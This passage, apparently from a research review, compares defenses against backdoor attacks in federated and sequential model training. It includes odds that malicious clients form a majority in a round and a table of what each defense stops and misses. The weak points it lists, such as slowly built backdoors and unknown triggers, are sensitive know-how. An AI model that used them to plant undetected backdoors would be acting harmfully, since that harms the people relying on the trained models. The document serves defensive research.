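Robust averages also need enough honest clients in each round. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) shows backdoor accuracy jumping in rounds where malicious clients happened to outnumber honest ones. If a fifth of a large pool is malicious and the server draws five clients per round, attackers form a majority in about 6 per cent of rounds and have about a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 rounds.

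A trusted server with its own clean data can manage with fewer honest clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a trusted server and one honest client, and a trusted client can temporarily act as the server. A group with one trusted member could therefore train in parallel and have that member judge the others' updates, instead of training in a chain with that member last. The method's guarantee limits how far the model falls short of the best one, but it does not rule out a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact.

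Switching from sequential training to averaging can hurt performance considerably when clients' data differ. In Nuding's most uneven traffic-sign test, averaging scored more than 40 points below sequential training. Averaging also requires a server that every client trusts.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted clients last, with early stopping | Late attacks and slowly learned backdoors in short training | Backdoors that are already established; a hacked trusted client | Not tested together; Nuding's attacker-first runs are the closest evidence |
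| Secret random order | An attacker choosing or predicting the last place | An attacker that comes last by chance | Probabilities are exact; no test of late backdoors |
| Final honest training | Many weakly established backdoors | Backdoors that survive fine-tuning | Fine-tuning is well studied, but not after a late turn in a chain |
| Clean test set | Attacks that clearly reduce accuracy | Unknown triggers and small drops | Nuding measured such drops; the blind spot follows from the method |
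| Cap on change per turn | A large change in one late turn | Backdoors built up slowly; it also restricts honest clients | Failed against backdoors in Rieger and colleagues' split-learning test |
| Averaging recent checkpoints | Part of a single late attack | Early attacks, which it can strengthen | Sinha and colleagues tested a related method against loss of accuracy only |
| Parallel averaging | The advantage of training last within a round | Forged updates, rounds with a malicious majority, and late rounds | Widely tested, with mixed results against backdoors |
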